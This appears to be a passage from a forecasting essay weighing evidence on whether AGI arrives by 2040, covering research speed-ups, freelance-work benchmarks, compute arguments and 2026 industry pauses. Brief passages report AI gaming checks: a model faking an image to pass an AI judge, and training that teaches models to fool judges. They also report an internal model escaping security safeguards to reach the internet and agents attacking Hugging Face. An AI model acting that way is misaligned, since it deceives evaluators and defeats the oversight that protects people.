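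The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but then changed his mind and raised a more serious objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute to test their ideas, so experiment compute has very likely grown faster than before.

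The table uses Cotra's simple assumptions to show how much this matters. It assumes that training compute and algorithms contributed equally to past progress, and it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Overall pace, experiment compute on trend | Overall pace, experiment compute at twice its trend level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |
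| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Doubling experiment compute halves the labour speed-up needed to explain a given pace. Greenblatt's model gives a similar result, where doubling experiment compute from its trend level produces a 1.24-times speed-up by itself. Tadepalli concludes that experiment compute probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

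AI may have indirectly caused some of the gain from that compute, if Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. This matters for explaining the gain but less for forecasting, because a company can raise the share of its chips that it uses for experiments only so far. After that, further growth in compute for experiments depends on buying more chips.

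### How far to believe the staff

The objection about compute would matter less if researchers were 12 times as productive, but there are good reasons to doubt self-reports. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. METR treats the new polls, which staff answered with emoji in Slack, as very weak evidence.

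A better trial has become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people most helped by AI were probably missing from the results. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The old result that AI slowed programmers down is out of date, but no comparable trial has measured the present effect.

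Tadepalli tests the reported speed-ups by asking what a company would give up to keep them. The sevenfold speed-up he used in his earlier explainer would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. This assumes that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, so losing 48 of every 49 researchers would slow the company as much as losing the models. By similar reasoning, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than those models. He doubts that its researchers would agree with either claim.

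For its November report, OpenAI asked its researchers almost this question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12 times. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The comparison may understate how much AI speeds up research. According to Tadepalli, the alternative in OpenAI's question was the older model GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever speed-up that model already gave. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better than the tools OpenAI's staff had in mind. People may also name a moderate number because they find it hard to imagine losing most of their team.

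OpenAI's researchers use the agents a lot, which suggests that they value them highly. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and that the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, although OpenAI's own cost is lower. But researchers don't pay for this themselves, and some of the work may have little value.

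The amount of code gives a different estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under several standard economic models this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple example, if coding accounts for a third of the value of research, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. The argument assumes that AI-written code is as good and as concise as code people wrote before 2025. If half of the extra code is padding, the same example gives about 1.65. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

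Self-reported speed-ups of 12 times, Kwa's figure of more than 2 and Tadepalli's 1.3 can't all be right, but they cover different companies and compare today's tools with different alternatives. A labour speed-up of 2 to 4 times seems easier to defend than either extreme. In the table above, this gives an overall pace of 1.2 to 1.5 times the old one if experiment compute stayed on trend, and 1.5 to 1.9 times if it doubled relative to trend. METR's estimate of twice the old pace could therefore be nearly right while its 80% attribution to AI is too high.

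Tadepalli's other evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Many people, including him, thought that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic permanently ahead, but Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon have done very well on benchmarks. Google's own measurements of research automation are closer to OpenAI's modest figures than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were now decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. However, following is easier than leading, since a company can learn from rivals' products and hire their staff. Tadepalli also grants that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

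McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In his 5 November post, he promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. A breakdown of experiment compute over time would help more than another staff survey.

### What the loop would do to a 2040 forecast

If the speed-up at Anthropic is real and spreads to other companies, it could matter even if progress doesn't accelerate further. The previous section estimated that progress from 2027 to 2040 would equal about nine years at the present pace if compute growth slows after 2028 and algorithms keep improving 3x a year. Suppose instead that AI makes algorithms improve a little over three times as fast as before, which would double today's overall pace. If that lasts only three years and algorithms then return to their old pace, the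 total rises from nine years to twelve. If it lasts until 2040, the total is about 23 years.

A runaway loop has a much larger effect. The next table combines the cases where the loop does and doesn't run away. If it does, the table assumes a 10% chance of no AGI by the end of 2040, because AI might master research but not other work. If it doesn't, the table uses the 55% to 70% chance from correcting the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts for past underestimates.

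| Chance that the loop runs away | Chance of no AGI by end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% to 64% |
| 30% | 42% to 52% |
| 50% | 33% to 40% |
| 80% | 19% to 22% |

Some panel members presumably expected a runaway loop already, so these figures are probably a few points too low.

If the 1.9 figure is right and AI causes most of it, a chance of about 50% seems reasonable. The evidence would show that AI can greatly speed up research while people still direct it, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but it would not show that r is high enough for the loop to continue on fixed chips. The central estimate of 1.2 is too low for that if experiments matter as much as labour. The chance of no AGI by 2040 would then be between a third and two fifths. The middle version of the claim would no longer be the best estimate, but the weak version could still be defended.

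If most of the speed-up comes from experiment compute, catching up or benchmark effects, a 10% to 30% chance is easier to justify, and the middle version remains about right. The chance isn't zero, because AI that adds little to research today could still automate it by 2033. Tadepalli's objections are to superintelligence arriving in 2027, and most of them are weaker over a fourteen-year period.

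The strong version fails in either case unless a runaway loop is very unlikely. Even if AGI could not arrive any other way, a chance of more than about 11% of such a loop would bring the probability of no AGI below 90%.

The AI Futures Project's forecast comes closer to ruling out the weak version. The middle of its range gives a 50% chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2027. That chance would fall to 10% by the end of 2040 if the annual chance of arrival after 2027 averaged about 12%. Someone who expected TED-AI in 2027 might well put the chance for 2028 higher than 12%. But if 2027 passed without TED-AI, that would also be evidence that the loop is weaker than the group now thinks, or that AI can learn to do excellent AI research long before it can do everyone else's job.

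## Testing the arguments that other work will take longer to automate

By 2030 a company might have AI that does all its AI research, while hospitals, schools and law firms still employ about as many people as they do now. If the AI can't do those jobs, AGI has not arrived. If it can but employers haven't adopted it, AGI exists and "no AGI by 2040" is false. Arguments for long timelines often mix these two cases.

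### Why skill at AI research might not spread

The AI Futures Project expects TED-AI soon after SAR. As Tadepalli describes it, the project's model treats the step between them as one more milestone in AI research. Building an AI lawyer or an AI manager is a research problem, so an AI that beats the best human team at AI research should solve it quickly. If that is right, any sign that AI is speeding up AI research is also a sign that AGI is close.

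People with long timelines usually reject that link because they think automating other work depends on things a company can't produce through in-house research, above all data from other fields. METR measured only how much AI has sped up AI research, so Tadepalli argues that its report should not change the mind of anyone who already expected progress to stall before reaching other work. He finds such a stall plausible but says he hasn't studied the question enough to argue for it.

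AI research suits machine learning unusually well. An agent can train a small model, find out within hours whether an idea worked, and repeat this thousands of times, while the company records every attempt. In other work, data may be scarce, because nobody writes down what a good negotiator notices in a meeting. Feedback may be slow, because a hospital manager may wait years to learn whether a reorganisation helped. Success may also be hard to judge, as with a novel or a legal strategy. *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, celebrates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also reports that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing.

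Slow feedback is the hardest of these to get around. If AI needs five rounds of trial and correction to learn a kind of decision whose results take two years to appear, learning it takes ten years, however fast the researchers think. Trying a thousand decisions at once gives more data per round but doesn't shorten the rounds. The best reply is that human managers learn the job within one career, from a modest number of such decisions, so learning it must require fairly little information. An SAR might then find a way for AI to learn the job from a similar amount.

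If SAR arrives at the end of 2028, the gap to AGI has to last twelve years for the 2040 claim to hold. If the chance of closing the gap is 6% a year, there is about an even chance that it will still be open at the end of 2040. The strong version of the claim requires an annual chance below 0.9%, while AI researchers better than any human team are working on the problem. The weak version allows an annual chance of up to about 17%.

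### Results on whole projects

The best public test of AI outside research and programming is the Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It consists of real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, of which 230 are private to stop developers from training on them. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

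The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority says yes.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
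| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) give Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%.

The best system's odds of success rose from roughly 1 in 39 to 1 in 5 in about eight months, a sevenfold increase. If the odds keep growing at that pace, its success rate will pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% before the end of that year. Progress would have to be eleven times slower for it to take until the end of 2040 to reach 90%.

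But the test setup changed along with the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer models could operate graphical programs such as Blender, and that a second AI criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget limit rose from $30 a project at launch to $150 for Fable 5. If only a quarter of the improvement came from the models, and the rest can't be repeated, the projected date for reaching 90% moves to about 2031.

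The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It tuned the AI judge on older models, which the judge scored about right, and then applied it to new ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, and an AI judge will miss this unless it opens the 3D file and sees that the actual model is crude and misshapen.

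This is good evidence that hard-to-judge work will take longer to automate. Training a model on such a judge's verdicts will partly train it to fool the judge, and having experts check every attempt is slow. But the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the critic improved the finished work, so imperfect feedback still seems to help.

AI fails more often on METR's tasks as they get longer, but its success rate on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. AI couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which professionals do quickly, but it took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Extending METR's time-horizon trend to a work-year therefore gives little evidence of when AI will be able to do this kind of work.

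Even a score of 100% would not amount to AGI. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They exclude work that requires conversations with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The argument about slow feedback is strongest for these kinds of work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to track AI's usefulness but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession.

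Epoch AI has since tried AI on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the institute's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small employer with demanding work, but it knows what current AI can do and how to use it.

Scores on professional tasks depend heavily on who chooses the tasks. On the company Mercor's own tests, *APEX Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores about 75% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) sets expert tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best model scored 12% on 2 November. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the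 lead despite being bad at software engineering, so strength in one field still doesn't guarantee strength in another.

The best evidence that other work won't lag far behind is an MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's output on over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. AI was improving gradually across nearly all the tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow sets of them. If that pattern holds, AI that can do AI research will probably also be good at most office work. But the study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which excludes many of the tasks in dispute.

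### Whether AGI needs a new method

Another argument is that today's systems can't learn on the job, and that no amount of training will change this. A large language model (LLM) stops learning when its developer finishes training it. It can keep notes and reread a long conversation, but the model itself is unchanged after a year of working for one company, whereas an employee is usually much better by then. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

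The other missing ability is learning from few examples. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, with Waymo's software, which has driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour the teenager covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 100,000 times as far. The gap is enormous, though the comparison somewhat overstates it. The teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how things move, and Waymo's cars drove well long before they reached 200 million miles.

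Several famous researchers think that closing it requires something new:

- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving in 2025 that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers them not a viable path. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions.
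- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.
- Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents lacked continual learning.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 2022 that scaling won't lead to AGI. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes the head of OpenAI betting that someone will find another architecture as big an advance as the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs.

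Marcus reads too much into Altman's words, since a person can expect a better architecture without thinking that AGI requires one. But in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents, most of them academics, also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

None of this settles when AGI will arrive. Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, so someone can agree with him about what is missing and still expect AGI well before 2040. The survey question was about scaling current approaches, and companies have already added to them. Progress sped up after they introduced reasoning training, a new method, in 2024.

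Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took up the question of dates in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants, for the sake of argument, that LLMs can't become AGI, and asks how long the wait for their successor should be. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a years will probably last about as long again. The chance that it lasts at least t more years is

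a / (a + t)

This is the base-rate formula from earlier with N set to 1. Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago, so the formula gives a median wait of nine years for another advance of that size, and a 25% chance of one within three. Modern deep learning began about sixteen years ago, which gives a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

The rule can also be applied to 2040. The last column of the table allows five years to develop the new method, about as long as it took to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. The last row, a sceptic's version, counts from 1989 instead of from the last big success. In that year, researchers described catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which is a main obstacle to continual learning.

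| What AGI is assumed to need | Years so far | Not found by end of 2040 | Not found by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advance as big as the transformer | 9 | 39% | 50% |
| An advance as big as deep learning | 16 | 53% | 64% |
| A full solution to catastrophic forgetting | 37 | 73% | 80% |

Even if LLMs are a dead end, the chance of no AGI by 2040 is between 39% and 80%. The 39% figure assumes that AGI requires one advance as big as the transformer, and requiring two independent advances of that size raises it to 63%. This range fits the middle version of the claim much better than the strong one.

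Alexander thinks the waits will be shorter than Lindy's Law suggests, because far more people now work on AI and AI will soon help them. He also doubts that the five years are necessary. Most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the chips to train a new kind of model at full size almost immediately. He argues that they already have many alternative ideas and will turn to them in earnest when LLMs stop improving, so progress will resume about where it stopped.

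That last step is the weakest. It assumes that one of the existing ideas will work, but researchers have had ideas about continual learning for decades. Some Astral Codex Ten readers cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people can't be turned into one that truly keeps learning. Others replied that companies freeze their models mostly for practical reasons, since they release a new version every few months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again each time. Another reader pointed out that learning on the job is of little use if it is too slow. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that people pick up in five or ten.

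The mathematics results of 2026 barely affect the argument about continual learning, because they did not require AI to learn a job over months.

### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil's April 2025 forecast, with a median of about twenty years, rests mainly on how fast AI is spreading through the economy, how much computing power it will need there, and his doubt that AI research can run ahead of everything else. It doesn't depend on AI lacking some necessary method. Events since then partly test each of the three points.

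He first asks which trend to extend. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, and the share of American income that goes to workers has moved so little that extending that trend gives a timeline of a century or more. He therefore prefers to extend revenue, particularly that of the chip maker NVIDIA, because nearly everyone who builds AI buys from it.

He bases his $20 trillion target on wages. Workers receive about 60% of American output, and jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. He lowers this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely.

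If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach the target in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had risen by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace reaching the target would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

That slowdown has not appeared in the revenue of AI companies, which grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 and faster still in early 2026. Here is his rule restarted from the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026, growing at 2025's rate of 4.8 times a year:

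| Revenue at which AI does all remote work | No slowdown | Growth rate falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | Late 2029 | Mid-2041 |
| $2 trillion | Mid-2028 | 2030 |

The top right figure is close to Erdil's original median of about 2045, even though revenue has grown much faster than he expected. The lower row shows how much the forecast depends on prices. If competition pushes the price of AI's work down to a tenth of the wage it replaces, AI could be doing all remote work while earning a tenth of his revenue target, and the forecast date becomes eleven years earlier.

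His argument about computing power starts from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the 1980s Moravec noticed that computers easily do some things that people find hard, such as arithmetic, but do badly at things any toddler can do, such as crossing a cluttered room. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining sight and movement and almost none on arithmetic. Erdil applies this to office work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to disappear as it reaches the work that human brains do best.

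The Remote Labor Index gives this claim some support. Only 15.8% of Fable 5's results were acceptable, so a client who spent the full $150 limit on every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, which is more than the average freelancer's fee. The $950 figure is an upper limit because most projects finished under budget. Prices also fall quickly. Anthropic charges considerably less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

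Erdil concludes that AI will need about as much computing power as the brains it replaces. He puts a brain at 10^15 operations a second, or about 8 × 10^24 for everyone alive, and NVIDIA's data-centre chips at about 4 × 10^21 in late 2024. If the chips' total grows 2.5x a year, as chip sales have, it matches all human brains around early 2033. If growth drops to 1.4x a year after 2028, the date is late 2040. But only some people do remote work. If there are 500 million of them, which is a guess, the same calculation gives 2030 without a slowdown and 2032 with one. The estimate for a brain is also very uncertain, and a tenfold error in either direction moves the slow-growth dates by about seven years.

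The calculation shows when AI could do everyone's work at once, but AGI needs only enough chips to demonstrate each kind of work. By Erdil's figures, the chips of 2024 already matched about four million brains in computing power. If a system in 2032 could do every desk job but the world had enough chips for only a tenth of that work, AGI would exist years before AI could do everyone's work at once.

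Another premise is that a software-only intelligence explosion is unlikely. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI won't master it much earlier, and that progress also needs experiments and real-world data. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the world's chips no more than doubled. METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this, because by Cotra's arithmetic, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve only about three times as fast. But if AI already makes Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, AI research is turning out to be easier to automate than other office work, whereas Erdil had expected the two to be about equally hard.

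The last premise is that AI needs broad use before it can improve quickly. This is a reason to expect rapid economic growth to come late. It is a weaker reason to expect late AGI, because AGI could arrive during the slower period. Erdil's 30% chance of full automation within ten years does not depend on an explosion.

### Robots and slow adoption

Moravec's paradox has held up best for physical work, but robots are improving. Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it was not trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or solving a puzzle cube. Anthropic also reports that the model beat most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's approach, learned to move objects it had not seen before.

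These are company claims about short tasks, and one of the tests is a simulation. A robot that opens bottles is still far from doing the work of a plumber, who works in cramped, wet spaces where a mistake can flood the house. Driverless cars in the 2010s are a good reason to expect that robots will take years to handle rare cases. A date after 2040 is therefore still defensible for HLMI, which includes plumbing and surgery, and for the cheap robots that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require. AGI as used here includes only mental work, so slow progress in robotics is no reason to expect it later.

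The same is true of slow adoption, with one exception. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold over decades, as electricity's did. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electric power because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Firms, courts and hospitals change slowly whatever AI can do, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

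*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a talk Narayanan gave to AI researchers in July, repeats the argument but allows one exception. He considers the framework correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI improving itself. Even then, he says, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less. He estimates that AI will change about 5% of jobs within ten years and add about 1.5% to GDP, though he calls the jobs figure "no more than a guesstimate" (Business Today, *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*). His estimate is based on how AI might develop through the late 2020s, so it is weak evidence about the 2030s. He also thinks AI can automate only simple office tasks for now. If he is right, that limit on its capabilities is evidence against early AGI.

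Some people have begun to apply the term AGI to systems that few employers could use in place of staff. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many. He asked the model to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, and it considered 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales representatives. It will be some time before anyone knows whether customers will pay for it.

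The table sets out which of the events compared in the first section each argument would delay.

| Argument | Events it delays most | Does it delay AGI as used here? |
|---|---|---|
| Data are scarce, or success is slow or hard to judge | TED-AI, the expert panel's AGI, remote work | Yes |
| AGI needs a new method | TED-AI and everything harder | Yes, until someone finds it |
| AI needs as much computing power as brains | Full automation of remote work | Hardly |
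| Robots lag behind software | HLMI, full automation of labour, transformative AGI | No |
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Remote work, transformative AGI, faster growth | Only indirectly |

The indirect effect in the last row is the exception. AI companies pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, and they learn from how customers use their products. If hospitals won't let AI work with patients, nobody collects the records that would teach it to run a ward. Slow adoption could therefore keep AI incapable as well as unused, especially in fields where data are already scarce. In fields that adopt AI quickly, such as software, the revenue and usage data help it improve faster.

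The first two arguments in the table, which affect AGI directly, overlap a great deal. Scarce data and slow feedback are serious obstacles mainly because AI needs far more examples than a person does. A method that let AI learn as efficiently as people would remove much of both problems, so a forecaster should not count them as two separate reasons for delay. If there is an even chance that AGI needs a new method, and a 39% to 73% chance, taken from the Lindy table, that nobody finds it by 2040, then that possibility alone gives a 20% to 37% chance of no AGI by 2040. This supports the weak version of the claim even before adding any chance that current methods could produce AGI but take longer than fourteen years. To support the strong version this way, a forecaster would have to be nearly certain both that AGI needs a new method and that nobody will find it in time.

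## Allowing for pauses, regulation and war

AGI could also fail to arrive by 2040 because people choose to stop building it, or because a war or financial crash takes away the chips and money they need. The trend lines and models discussed so far leave out these possibilities, and many of the forecasts with the earliest dates exclude them explicitly.

### What the short forecasts assume

Lifland and colleagues forecast an SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their August post, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, sets a broader condition, that things go "as fast as is technically feasible". A war that destroyed chip plants would violate only the second condition, since nobody would have slowed AI on purpose. The group admits that its earlier documents implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some members were assuming they did not. It now leaves slowdowns out because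 it thinks this makes the forecasts more informative.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown has to be adjusted for the chance of one. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 25% chance that a slowdown pushes it past that date. The overall probability is then 60% (0.75 × 0.8). The forecast can also change the chance of a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the more people believe their forecast dates, the more likely a pause becomes.

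### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack and AI's growing role in AI research as his reasons for wanting to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well. Its title borrows from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of leading AI companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

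Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and the interruptions so far have been short.

| Company and period | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Wider release of Mythos | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, from September | Training and evaluation of most of its most capable models | A new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out within 10 weeks |
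| Anthropic, November to January | Main training run of its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 2 weeks per model |

The August figure comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused again in September because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay, which it will extend if it is unhappy with its progress on safety by January.

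Outsiders can't check much about Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and it released its new products on schedule. Smaller internal experiments also continued, which makes up for some of the lost time.

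Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true of the race between companies, but AGI arrives when the first company builds it. If one company stops for six weeks while its rivals continue, AGI arrives at most six weeks later, out of the roughly 730 weeks between the end of 2026 and the end of 2040.

### Laws and agreements

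Amodei proposed American legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of dangerous models, and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. If AGI is ten model generations away, 90-day waits would add at most two and a half years, and probably less, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The power to block training could cause a much longer delay if regulators set a low threshold and safety research failed to satisfy them.

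On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which companies could raise as their safeguards improved. Such limits would allow AGI, which only has to match skilled people.

Opposition to any slowdown is strong. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells the chips, disagrees with Amodei and Altman, and that President Trump is sceptical. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning a leading company is writing rules to hold back its competitors. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether this would be legal.

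Politics may change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. But a law that binds only American companies would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese developers could reach the same point about a year later, or somewhat later than that if they rely on copying American progress.

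Governments have so far agreed to very little. In September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The United States and China also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and announced a dialogue on the subject, but neither step limits what anyone may build.

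Researchers have drafted much stronger agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Its drafters accept that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would lose its technological lead and that inspections might leak secrets. If countries signed such a treaty before anyone built AGI, and obeyed it, AGI would probably not arrive by 2040.

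The best-known proposal would not have that effect, despite its title. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* describes how the deal would work:

- Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and everyone temporarily stops training new models.
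- After long negotiations, training resumes, but the leading companies have to publish their algorithms and let others examine their models.
- Each side builds its new data centres within the other's military reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that neither can keep them if the deal collapses.

Under the plan, the countries sign an agreement in 2029, hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, and then pause until 2040. AI at that level meets the definition of AGI used here, so if the plan worked perfectly, AGI would arrive by 2035 at the latest and "no AGI by 2040" would be false.

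The group prefers this to a complete pause partly because it doubts that a complete one would last. It notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after thirty years, and it expects that even a well-run full pause on AI "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". A treaty signed at the start of 2029 has about a 44% chance of lasting to the end of 2040 if it has an even chance of surviving ten years, and about a 76% chance if it has an even chance of surviving thirty.

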